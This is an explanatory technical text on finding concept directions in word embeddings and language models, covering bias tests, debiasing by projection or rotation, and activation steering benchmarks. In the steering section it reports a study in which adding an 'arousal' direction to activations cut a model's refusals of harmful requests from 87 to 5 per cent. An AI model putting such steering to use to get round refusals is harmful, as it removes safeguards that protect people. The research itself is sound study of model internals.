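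In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) trained a separate embedding for each of 99 countries on English-language tweets from 2018. They then projected themed sets of words onto the difference between the female and male means. Words about government projected further toward the female mean in countries where women had more political power, and this explained 28 per cent of the variation in an index of political empowerment. Four random word sets never explained more than 9 per cent of the variation in any statistic. Across 51 American regions, words about threats projected further toward the female mean where women earned less relative to men, which explained 51 per cent of the variation.

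These figures are probably too high. For each theme, the researchers could select the most predictive words using a fifth of the countries, but then measured the fit on all the countries, including that fifth. They also compared nine sets of words with 18 international statistics, so they had 162 chances to find a strong relationship. The result for threats also depended on the embedding method. When the researchers used all the regions to select words, the variation explained fell from 61 per cent with word2vec to 30 per cent with GloVe. And a correlation between regions can't show whether language affects pay, pay affects language, or something else affects both.

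## Removing or rotating a direction as a test

If a direction represents a concept, removing it from every word vector should make the concept hard to detect and change little else. Most of these experiments come from research on debiasing, which tries to stop systems that use word vectors from relying on gender or race. The results also indicate how much of a concept lies along a single direction.

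A removal test has four steps:

1. Divide the words for each pole into two halves, and compute the concept direction from the first half.
2. Remove the direction from every word vector.
3. Check how well a newly trained classifier can still tell the poles apart in the second half.
4. Remove random directions instead, for comparison, and check what else each removal changed.

Many published tests use the same words to find the direction and to test its removal, which can make the removal look far more complete than it is.

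### Linear projection

Linear projection subtracts from each word vector w its component along the concept direction v:

w′ = w − (w · v) v.

In the three-dimensional example, the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The male mean, (3, 2, 2), has a score of 3.4, so the projection subtracts 3.4 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (2.04, 0, 2.72) and leaves (0.96, 2, −0.72). The female mean, (0, 2, −2), has a score of −1.6. Subtracting −1.6 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (−0.96, 0, −1.28) also leaves (0.96, 2, −0.72).

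| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| he | (4, 3, 2) | (1.60, 3, −1.20) |
| man | (2, 1, 2) | (0.32, 1, −0.24) |
| she | (0, 2, −1) | (0.48, 2, −0.36) |
| woman | (0, 2, −3) | (1.44, 2, −1.08) |

This projection always makes the class means equal, because they differ only along the direction it removes. The same would happen with two lists of random words, so equal means are not evidence that a direction matches its label.

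### What equal means guarantee

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess exactly when the class means are equal. The loss can be any convex function of the classifier's output, such as the one logistic regression minimises.

If the two class means coincide, no linear classifier can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the coordinates, so its average output for a set of words equals its output at the set's mean. With a convex loss, the average loss for the set is at least the loss at that average output. When the means coincide, the classifier gives the same output at both, so guessing that output for every word does at least as well. If the means differ, tilting a constant classifier slightly towards one of them lowers the loss in logistic regression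 below that of the constant guess.

Logistic regression fitted to the four projected words therefore gives each a 50 per cent chance of being male. But the theorem doesn't cover accuracy, which is not a convex loss. A linear rule that calls a word male if its second coordinate is above 2.5 gets three of the four words right. A non-linear rule can get all four right, because the second coordinate is 2 for both female words and 1 or 3 for the male ones.

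Equal means can also hide differences within subgroups. Suppose that occupations have these positions on one of the coordinates left after a projection:

| | Well paid | Badly paid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male occupations | 1 (three quarters of them) | −1 (one quarter) | 0.5 |
| Female occupations | 2 (one quarter of them) | 0 (three quarters) | 0.5 |

The two averages are equal, but anyone who knows how well an occupation pays can read its gender from the coordinate. To fix this, the gender means must be equal within each pay level as well as overall. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that, if gender and pay are associated, this also removes the difference between the means for well-paid and badly paid occupations. They also found that after they removed the presence of a chest tube from vectors for chest X-rays, a classifier could still detect the tube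 among patients with the same diagnosis.

He and colleagues also stress that the guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the removal. In the example with eight words in each set, the earlier formulas for chance differences put the measured direction 51 degrees from the real one. Removing it would leave 78 per cent of the length of the real difference (the sine of 51 degrees is 0.78). With 32 words in each set, 52 per cent would remain, and with 7,500, about 4 per cent. A classifier trained on other words can use whatever remains.

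### One projection or thirty-five

Removing the normal of a linear classifier generally leaves the class means different, so another classifier can often still separate the sets. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore use iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, removes its normal from all the vectors, and repeats both steps on the result. They explain that several directions can each capture part of the concept.

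Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compared INLP with a single projection along the difference of means, which they call mean projection. From the 150,000 most common words in a GloVe embedding, they took the 7,500 closest to he − she and the 7,500 closest to she − he. After one mean projection, a linear classifier separated the two sets with 50.6 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5 per cent. The researchers think this is because INLP's support vector machine relies on words at the edges of the two sets.

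The single projection also changed less in the rest of the space.

| | One mean projection | 35 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Changes among 120 nearest neighbours of random words | 8 | 43 |
| Changes among 66 nearest neighbours of first names | 24 | 56 |
| Correlation with human ratings of word similarity | 0.385 | 0.489 |
| WEAT, names with career and family | 0.173 | 0.008 |
| WEAT, names with science and arts | 0.110 | −0.310 |

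INLP looks better than a single mean projection on word similarity and on the career test. To find out why, Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed one mean projection with 34 random ones. This raised the average similarity correlation from 0.373 for the untreated vectors to 0.478, and 35 random projections alone raised it to 0.447. The random projections also lowered the career score to about INLP's level, but only after a first step that removed gender. Most of INLP's apparent advantage therefore seems to come from reducing the number of dimensions, which has nothing to do with gender.

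This comparison is just as important when researchers remove a concept from a language model to see whether the model uses it. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found that removing grammatical relations from BERT with INLP harmed word prediction less than removing the same number of random directions, whereas mean projection harmed it more than its random control. When they added the correct grammatical labels back after each removal, performance recovered better after mean projection than after INLP, which suggests that mean projection had removed less unrelated information.

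### The smallest change that makes the means equal

The equal-means theorem requires a removal to cancel the difference of means, but it leaves open where each word should end up. Belrose and colleagues used this freedom to find the removal that changes the vectors least, as measured by the average squared distance each word moves. Their method is also called LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure. For two word sets, its formula simplifies to

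w′ = w − [u · (w − m) / (u · d)] d, where u = Σ⁻¹d.

Here d is the difference of means, m is the mean of all the words, and Σ is their covariance matrix. LEACE moves each word along d, as mean projection does, but the distance depends on the word's score on u, which points the same way as the corrected direction from linear discriminant analysis.

In the earlier example with formality, the difference of means was (2, 0), and within each set both coordinates had a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If the two sets are equally large and the mean of all the words is at the origin, mean projection sets every word's first coordinate to zero. LEACE sets it to 0.8 times the second coordinate, which preserves the part of that first coordinate that formality predicts. The average squared change is 1.36 with LEACE and 2 with mean projection.

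LEACE has the disadvantage of needing an estimate of Σ, which a short word list cannot provide. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that mean projection and LEACE performed about equally well in BERT. They recommend starting with mean projection and adding LEACE if the control tests reveal a problem. One possible problem is that a single extreme word can pull a class mean, and with it the direction, away from the rest of the set.

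### Why gender clusters survived debiasing

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) concluded that debiasing mostly hides gender bias instead of removing it. The embeddings they tested included word2vec vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had altered with a method called hard debiasing. This method removes a gender direction from every word that isn't gendered by definition, and makes each of those words equally close to both members of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather".

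Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by their original scores on he − she, leaving out words gendered by definition. They then sorted the 1,000 words into two groups with k-means, a clustering algorithm. The groups matched the words' original gender scores with 99.9 per cent accuracy before debiasing and 92.5 per cent after it. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The correlation between a word's original gender score and the share of male words among its neighbours was 0.74 before debiasing and 0.69 after it.

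They also trained a classifier with a curved boundary on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 98.3 per cent before debiasing and 88.9 per cent after.

These results seem to contradict the 50.6 per cent that Haghighatkhah and colleagues found, but the two studies removed different directions and used different classifiers.

| | Gonen and Goldberg | Haghighatkhah and colleagues |
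|---|---|---|
| Embedding | word2vec | GloVe |
| Direction removed | Top component of ten pair offsets | Difference of means of thousands of strongly gendered words |
| Words tested | Strongly gendered words, except those gendered by definition | Strongly gendered words, selected in the same way as those that defined the direction |
| Match between clusters and gender | 92.5% accuracy | Almost none |
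| Linear classifier | Not reported | 50.6% |
| Non-linear classifier | 88.9% | 81.6% |

The choice of direction explains much of the difference in the clusters. The ten pairs consist of words such as "she" and "he", while most of the tested words were gendered only by association, so removing a direction computed from the pairs does not make the means of the other words coincide. Dev and Phillips's two gender directions are 36 degrees apart, so removing one leaves 59 per cent of the length of a difference along the other.

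K-means separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so it depends on the same kind of linear difference that mean projection removes. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the clustering after removing a direction computed from strongly gendered words. The match between clusters and gender was then only 0.53 per cent, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent.

A non-linear classifier can still find gender after either removal. In the mean projection study, a small neural network was 81.6 per cent accurate after one mean projection and 85.0 per cent accurate after 35 rounds of INLP. For stereotyped professions, 74.5 per cent of the nearest neighbours still had the same gender bias after mean projection, compared with 85.2 per cent before it. Gonen and Goldberg were therefore right that the vectors still contain a lot of information about gender, but their cluster result is evidence about a direction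 from ten pairs more than about linear projection in general. Because the embeddings also differed, we cannot tell from the two studies exactly how much of the gap is due to the direction.

### Removing more components

Removing more principal components of the same pair offsets does not reliably solve the problem. Kresin and colleagues removed up to about ten in GloVe, word2vec and fastText. The average absolute gender score of neutral words dropped almost to zero after the first component and stayed there. WEAT scores fell more slowly, sometimes rose again, and behaved differently in each embedding. Removing more components also moved the words further from their original positions and left them with fewer of their original neighbours.

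Projecting out a direction by definition sets every word's score on it to zero, so a low score does not show that gender has gone. Removing more components also necessarily moves the words further. The WEAT result is more informative. It did not follow the gender score, which suggests that the associations WEAT measures lie partly outside the main gender direction. The study has no comparison with random directions, so it cannot show how much of the damage to neighbours is specific to gender.

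Dev and Phillips designed partial projection, a gentler alternative, for long word vectors that happen to have a component along the concept direction. It removes less of a word's concept component when more of the word's length lies in other directions. It performed about as well as linear projection on their bias tests and slightly better on a standard analogy test, where it scored at most 0.571, linear projection scored 0.565, and the untreated vectors scored 0.623.

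In *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) applied both methods to vectors that combine words for gender and race. They removed directions for warmth and competence, two dimensions on which people judge social groups. Partial projection disrupted the words' neighbourhoods less than stronger projections did, but stronger projections could improve analogies.

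### Rotating one concept away from another

Removing a gender direction also removes gender information that a system may need. In *OSCaR*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) tested a program that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the program gave a 97 per cent probability that "A woman sold a watch" follows from "A matriarch sold a watch". After linear projection removed the gender direction, the probability fell to 16 per cent.

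OSCaR instead rotates one concept direction until it is perpendicular to another. Both concepts remain in the space, but moving a word along one direction no longer changes its score on the other. In a 300-dimensional embedding, the method changes only the plane that contains the two directions and leaves the other 298 dimensions unchanged.

OSCaR rotates different words by different amounts, because turning the whole plane would preserve the angle between the two directions. If the directions are 60 degrees apart, words along the first stay where they are and words along the second turn by 30 degrees. The rotation changes gradually for words in between.

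| Angle from the first direction | Rotation | New angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 30° | 15° | 45° |
| 60° (the second direction) | 30° | 90° |
| 120° | 15° | 135° |
| 180° | 0° | 180° |

Aboagye and colleagues found a flaw in this procedure. OSCaR rotates words around the origin, but the word sets may all lie far from the origin on the same side. Suppose the first direction is horizontal, the unpleasant mean is at (10, 0) and the pleasant mean is at (10.5, 0.87). The line between the means rises at 60 degrees, but both means are within 5 degrees of the horizontal when measured from the origin, so OSCaR hardly moves them. The line between them turns to about 71 degrees instead of the intended 90.

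For gender and pleasantness in GloVe, OSCaR increased the dot product of the two directions from 0.029 to 0.128 after one round and to 0.667 after ten. But the WEAT score fell from 0.610 to 0.385 after one round and to 0.250 after ten, so a lower WEAT score does not mean that two directions have become perpendicular.

Their own method, iterative subspace rectification, adds two steps. Before rotating, it moves the origin to the average of the four class means,

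c = (m_A + m_B + m_X + m_Y) / 4,

and afterwards it moves the origin back. If the midpoint of the gender means and the midpoint of the pleasantness means coincide, the two means of each concept lie on opposite sides of the new origin, and one rotation makes the directions perpendicular. Real midpoints rarely coincide, so the method recomputes the means and repeats the whole procedure. The dot product of gender and pleasantness fell to 0.007 after one round, 0.002 after two and 0.000 after three.

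The method also works with more than two concepts. Aboagye and colleagues applied it to gendered words, pleasantness, and names common in the United States or Mexico. After five rounds, all three dot products were below 0.006. The WEAT score for the names and pleasantness fell from 1.151 to 0.142.

### Testing on the words used for fitting

Aboagye and colleagues first compared the methods using short word lists for both fitting and testing, then did the same with lists of 100 words. Finally, they split the longer lists in half at random, fitted each method on one half and calculated WEAT on the other. They repeated the split ten times and averaged the results. The table shows the scores for gender and pleasantness.

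| Treatment | Short lists, same words | Long lists, same words | Long lists, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.610 | 0.334 | 0.331 |
| Linear projection | 0.825 | 0.082 | 0.033 |
| INLP | 0.475 | 0.129 | 0.109 |
| OSCaR, one round | 0.385 | 0.218 | 0.103 |
| Iterative subspace rectification | 0.026 | 0.009 | 0.087 |

On the short lists, rectification almost eliminates the bias, while projection seems to make it worse, raising the effect size from 0.610 to 0.825. Chance could easily explain that rise, because random splits of the 16 gendered words give effect sizes with a standard deviation of 0.52. A projection can also raise the effect size by reducing the spread of the association scores, even if the gap shrinks.

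Projecting out the exact difference between the two gender means should have brought the gap close to zero. The gap may have remained because the direction came from other words, since many papers compute the gender direction from "he" and "she" alone. It may also have remained because cosine similarity rescales the vectors after the projection, which can move the means apart again.

Rectification repeats its rotation until a quantity almost identical to WEAT's numerator reaches zero. Its WEAT score of 0.026 on the same words therefore mainly confirms that the procedure has converged.

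When the long lists were split, rectification reduced the score by 97 per cent on the halves used for fitting but by only 74 per cent on the held-out halves. Projection reduced it by 76 per cent on the halves used for fitting and 90 per cent on the held-out halves. This doesn't show that projection is better, because the remaining held-out scores, 0.087 after rectification and 0.033 after projection, are both close to zero compared with the standard deviation of 0.20 for random splits of 100 words.

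On the words used for fitting, rectification scored lower than projection for seven of the eight pairs of concepts, but on held-out words it did so for only three. For gendered words and gendered names, rectification reduced the score from 1.671 to 0.007 on the fitting words, but only from 1.680 to 1.076 on held-out words.

Aboagye and colleagues suggest that the split is noisy because some words are irreplaceable in defining a concept. Noise could explain a score of 0.087 but is unlikely to explain one of 1.076. If some words are irreplaceable, a direction computed without them represents the concept less well, and a removal test is supposed to reveal that.

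### Other names and other word lists

Dev and Phillips tested projection on held-out names. They computed a direction from half of the names for each social group, removed it, and measured how strongly the other half was associated with positive and negative words. They averaged the scores over three selections of names.

| Names compared | WEAT before | WEAT after |
|---|---|---|
| European American and African American | 1.803 | 0.425 |
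| European American and Hispanic | 1.461 | 0.480 |
| Younger and older people | 0.915 | 0.704 |

The two ethnicity directions clearly generalized to new names. The test on the age direction removed less than a quarter of the association with positive and negative words, so that direction either represents age poorly or misses the part of age related to those words.

Their gender experiments use a different kind of word in the test. The Embedding Coherence Test compares occupations' similarity to the male and female means, and the best score is again 1.

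| Direction removed | Coherence, gendered words | Coherence, names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| From gendered word pairs | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| From names | 0.943 | 0.999 |

Removing each direction gave an almost perfect score on the kind of word that defined it and a lower score on the other kind, though still much better than with no removal. This is good evidence that names and gendered words share a large part of the gender direction. But on a WEAT for careers and family, removing either direction lowered the score by only about a quarter, from 1.623 to 1.233 with the word pairs and 1.219 with the names.

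### Does the concept survive?

Aboagye and colleagues introduced the Self Word Embedding Association Test (SWEAT) to check whether a treatment preserves a concept. It randomly splits the male words and the female words each in half, then runs WEAT with one half of each set as targets and the other half of each as attributes. It averages the score over ten splits. The final score is high if male words are still more similar to other male words than to female ones, and close to zero if that distinction has disappeared.

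| Concept | Before | After linear projection | After rectification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered words | 1.767 | 1.269 | 1.768 |
| Gendered names | 1.904 | 1.089 | 1.904 |
| Achievement and anxiety | 1.868 | 0.544 | 1.871 |
| Career and family | 1.876 | 0.353 | 1.853 |
| Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.876 | 0.033 | 1.874 |

Rectification preserved every distinction almost perfectly. INLP reduced the score for gendered words to 0.553, and ten rounds of OSCaR reduced it to 0.642. Near the top of the WEAT scale, a small change in score reflects a larger change in the separation between the word sets. By the earlier formula, the fall from 1.767 to 1.269 means that the gap between male and female words shrank from about 3.8 within-set standard deviations to about 1.6.

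Aboagye and colleagues want to preserve the concept, so they treat a high SWEAT score as good. In a removal test, a high score after projection is bad because it means the direction did not contain the whole distinction. Removing the pleasantness direction leaves almost none of the distinction between its own words, so it passes. The gender direction fails because its remaining score of 1.269 is still more than six times the standard deviation that random splits of 100 words would give.

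## Using the method on sentences and inside language models

A language model passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers that change it step by step, so a word's vector depends on the layer as well as on the sentence. Before subtracting any means, the user has to make four choices:

1. which sentences to put each word in
2. which token's vector to use, if the model splits the word
3. which layer to take the vector from
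4. whether to average over several sentences.

The formula itself stays the same, but these choices can change the result as much as the choice of seed words does.

### Tokens and layers

Most current language models process text from left to right, so a token's vector reflects only the text up to that point. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". "Bar" has the same vector in both sentences because the words that distinguish its two meanings come later. BERT uses the words on both sides, so it doesn't have this problem.

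The same thing happens inside a word. If a model splits "unpleasant" into "un" and "pleasant", the vector for "un" contains nothing about what follows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*. They trained a linear classifier on WEAT's 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words and used its normal as a valence direction. The table shows the correlations between human ratings of words in a published lexicon and the words' scores along this direction.

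| Model | First token | Average of tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The last token did best in all four models. The lexicon may include some of the seed words, which would raise all the correlations, but this is unlikely to explain the large gap between first and last tokens. Subtracting means requires the same choice of token, although this direction was not found that way.

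No layer is best for every concept, so researchers usually try many and keep the one that works best. They should choose it using data separate from the test data. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for directions that separate correct programs from incorrect ones. When they chose the layer on validation data, differences of means averaged 56.7 per cent accuracy on one benchmark. Choosing the best layer after seeing the test results would have raised this to 61.6 per cent without improving the method.

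### Template sentences

The simplest way to give a word a context is to put it in a sentence that adds almost no meaning of its own, such as "This is Katie." *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses templates like this to extend WEAT to whole sentences. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) inserts every target and attribute word into several templates, computes one vector per sentence, and applies the WEAT formula to these vectors.

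Of the seven systems tested, the table shows effect sizes for an average of GloVe vectors and for three early language models, with each word alone and in template sentences.

| Targets and attributes | Input | GloVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects; pleasantness | Words | 1.50 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| | Sentences | 1.56 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| European American and African American names; pleasantness | Words | 1.41 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
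| | Sentences | 0.52 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male and female names; career and family | Words | 1.81 | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| | Sentences | 1.74 | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The language models seem much less biased than GloVe, but the test may be missing associations in them. It finds only a weak preference for flowers over insects in these models, though that association is common in ordinary text. May and colleagues warn that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that a model has none.

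They also found results that are hard to believe. The mathematics-versus-arts and science-versus-arts tests should give similar results, since they concern nearly the same stereotype, but their p-values were 0.00001 and 0.14 in BERT, and 0.89 and 0.0001 in GPT. The researchers suggest that the templates are less neutral than they look, or that cosine similarity is a poor measure for these vectors.

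The choice of template can reverse the sign of the effect. One test compared women's and men's names with words for competence. In BERT, the effect size was −0.81 for words alone, 0.39 in bland templates, and 1.17 in sentences such as "The engineer is competent." None of the three was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

SEAT's p-values should also be treated with caution because each name appears in several sentences. The permutation test treats these sentences as separate items, although they are nearly identical. When the two groups of names were placed in template sentences, the effect size in GloVe fell from 1.41 to 0.52, yet the result remained highly significant. Shuffling the names while keeping each name's sentences together would give a fairer p-value.

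### Averaging over natural sentences

Averaging a word's vectors over many real sentences reduces the influence of any single sentence, but it doesn't remove differences between the kinds of sentences two words appear in. If "she" appears more often than "he" in sentences about nursing, the difference between their average vectors will include a component related to nursing.

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, avoided this by using the same sentences for both words in a pair. They took 3,000 Wikipedia sentences containing each gendered word and copied each one with the gendered words swapped. Each word then had 6,000 contexts, identical to its partner's except for the swaps. The sentences therefore contribute about the same to both words, and that contribution largely cancels in the subtraction.

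Their gender direction was the top component of nine pair offsets rather than the difference of means. To test it, they computed vectors for 470 first names in a fixed set of sentences and trained classifiers to predict whether most people with each name were female. One classifier used the whole vector and another used only the projection score.

| Model | Accuracy, whole vector | Accuracy, projection score | Accuracy, random direction |
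|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

The single score did about as well as the whole vector in Llama, better in two models and worse in Mistral. A classifier that uses thousands of coordinates can easily overfit when it has only about 330 names for training, so the better results don't mean that the projection added information. Because no names were used to build the direction, its performance on them is good evidence that it extends beyond its seed words.

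Researchers can also use contextual vectors to track one name's score across sentences. The score moved towards the female end near "nurse" and towards the male end near "comedian". The scores had only a limited correlation with the models' biased predictions of people's occupations, so the earlier warning about using WEAT to predict bias in applications still applies.

### Choosing sentences that separate the poles

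Some sentences say little about which of two opposites they contain. "It was a ___ day" suits both "happy" and "sad", so the vectors of the two words in that sentence may be very similar. Lucy and colleagues therefore selected sentences before computing their antonym axes in BERT:

1. Collect up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences for each adjective.
2. Hide the adjective and have BERT estimate the probability of its synonyms and antonyms in the gap.
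3. Discard sentences in which the antonyms are more probable on average.
4. Keep the 100 sentences in which the synonyms are most probable.
5. Average the adjectives' vectors in these sentences for each pole, and subtract one pole's mean from the other's.

They counted an axis as consistent if the left-out adjectives at each pole fell on the correct side on average. The table shows how many of the 723 axes passed, with and without standardizing every coordinate to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

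| Sentences | Raw vectors | Standardized vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 393 | 468 |
| Selected | 436 | 512 |

GloVe had 503 consistent axes, more than BERT with either kind of raw vector, so a contextual model is not necessarily better than a static embedding for scoring words in general. But when three people ranked the five methods' descriptions of occupations, they gave the selected, standardized BERT axes an average rank of 1.97 and GloVe 3.49, where 1 is best.

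The researchers also tested whether the axes could measure context alone. They replaced every occupation in their sentences with "person" and averaged the new vectors. The highest-scoring axes were similar whether the sentences had been about athletes or scientists, because the word "person" had more influence than the words around it. Differences appeared only when they compared each score with the usual score of "person" in other sentences. Anyone measuring how a text portrays a person should make the same comparison.

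### When all vectors point the same way

Contextual vectors are often anisotropic, meaning they tend to point in similar directions, so even unrelated words can have a high cosine similarity. One cause is an offset that the vectors share. Suppose the pleasant words average (10, 1) and the unpleasant words average (10, −1). The cosine between these means is 0.98, although they differ clearly in the second coordinate. Subtracting the means gives (0, 2), which removes the shared offset of 10.

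The offset still shifts every projection score by the same amount, so the midpoint is a safer zero point than the origin. It also lengthens every vector, which makes cosines with the direction misleadingly small. Before scaling vectors to length one, it is better to subtract the average vector of a large sample of words. Otherwise, scaling leaves different amounts of the offset in longer and shorter vectors, and it no longer cancels.

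A few coordinates with very large variance are a harder problem. Suppose one coordinate is unrelated to the concept and has a standard deviation of 50, while the concept changes another coordinate by 2. With eight words in each set, chance will typically make the means differ by 50 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 25 in the first coordinate. The computed direction is then about (25, 2), which is 85 degrees from the concept's direction.

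Standardizing divides the first coordinate by 50, which reduces the chance difference to 0.5. If the second coordinate already has a standard deviation of 1, the direction becomes (0.5, 2), only 14 degrees from the concept. Standardizing is a simple form of the covariance correction that ignores correlations between coordinates. It suits short word lists because the standard deviations can come from unlabeled words, of which Lucy and colleagues used about 370,000.

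Their results fit this explanation, since standardizing added 75 or 76 consistent axes in BERT but slightly reduced consistency in GloVe. But they did not test the cause, and standardizing also removes the shared offset from the word being scored. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give anisotropy as their reason for using a projection instead of comparing cosines between words. A projection helps with the offset, but not with noisy coordinates that have influenced the direction.

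### From words to whole texts

The two sets can contain whole texts instead of words. To find a direction for anger, one can run a language model on many angry texts and many neutral ones, take one internal vector, also called an activation, from each text, and subtract the neutral mean from the angry mean. The vector usually comes from the last token, which reflects the whole text, or from an average over all tokens.

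Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used this method to find vectors for 27 emotions. They started with about 211,000 labeled texts, kept those with exactly one label, and subtracted the mean for neutral texts from the mean for each emotion. They used a different method to find the final axes for valence and arousal. They asked the model to rate the emotion names on both scales, then used principal components and ridge regression to find the directions that best predicted its ratings.

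For the 27 emotions, the fitted scores correlated at 0.97 with the model's valence ratings and 0.87 with its arousal ratings. In a harder test against human ratings of 44,728 words, the correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, each at its best layer.

Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on situations that a single word does not describe. This may be part of the reason but is unlikely to be all of it, because Plisiecki's directions, fitted to human ratings using static word vectors, reached 0.58 for arousal, although on the same words used to fit them. A direction found from the texts may also work less well on isolated words, just as directions from one kind of image can fail on another.

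### Detection and steering

A direction in a language model has two uses. Detection computes projection scores to find texts that contain the concept. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it writes:

h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the activation, v is the concept direction and α sets the strength. Because v has length one, adding αv to h raises the projection score by exactly α for any v, even a random one. A higher score is therefore no evidence that steering works, which can only be judged from the model's output.

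*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison so far. It covers 500 concepts and two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. Each method had 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept scores above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is low if any one of them is low.

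| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Rank-1 representation finetuning | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Top component of the positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

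A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from unlabeled activations and represents each activation with only a few of them. Rank-1 representation finetuning, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction jointly for detection and steering.

The difference of means detected concepts as well as any other method, and the linear classifier did almost equally well. Counting words, without looking inside the model, came close, which suggests that many of the concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary. In the training data, GPT-4o mini wrote the examples with the concept and the Gemma model wrote those without it, so each difference of means probably also includes a difference between the two models' writing styles.

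The difference of means steered the model more than twice as well as the linear classifier did, though far less well than a prompt asking the model to include the concept. The method is a useful baseline for studying a model's internal representations, but it doesn't replace prompting.

#### Why the best detector steers badly

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment, from the difference of means to one strongly corrected for covariance, in three models from different families. It compares them at steering strengths that change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so that no direction looks better just because it disturbs the model more.

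The best corrected directions scored 0.96 to 0.98 on detection, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction that detected best had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 per cent better than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when detection and steering used matching texts.

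This agrees with the earlier distinction between sorting examples and describing how their averages differ. A good detector uses coordinates that cancel noise, but pushing the model along those coordinates doesn't necessarily change the concept. The large gap in detection seems to contradict AxBench, where the two kinds of direction detected concepts equally well. A plausible reason is that a concept such as baseball has its own vocabulary, while true and false answers use much the same words.

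A direction that detects a concept well may not have a fixed relationship with the model's output. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) reports that differences of means separated held-out texts with and without a target concept, but that activations with the same projection score could lead to different probabilities of the concept appearing in the model's next word.

#### Steering can work for another reason

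Sun and colleagues' arousal axis predicted human ratings poorly but had large effects on model behaviour. Lowering arousal increased refusals from 20 to 86 per cent on one set of questions. Raising it reduced refusals of harmful requests from 87 to 5 per cent, while random directions had no systematic effect. Sun and colleagues suggest that words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "can't", lie in a different region of the valence-arousal plane from words such as "sure", so steering would directly change the probability of those words. These results show that the direction influences refusal, but they are weak evidence that "arousal" is the right name for it.

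#### Sparse autoencoders after AxBench

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) explains that a mean difference is computed from examples of the desired behaviour, while a sparse autoencoder finds many possible directions without such examples. Someone still has to work out what each autoencoder feature represents. A language model wrote the labels for the AxBench features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels were partly responsible for the weak results.

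Jørgensen and Hansen matched sparse autoencoder features to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a steering strength for each feature. The features came close to AxBench's results for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615, but not to its results for prompting. However, the researchers kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, after removing features that seemed unlikely to affect the output. Their results show that sparse autoencoders contain some good steering directions, but not that they contain one for any concept a user might choose, which is what a difference of means offers.

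### Words in images

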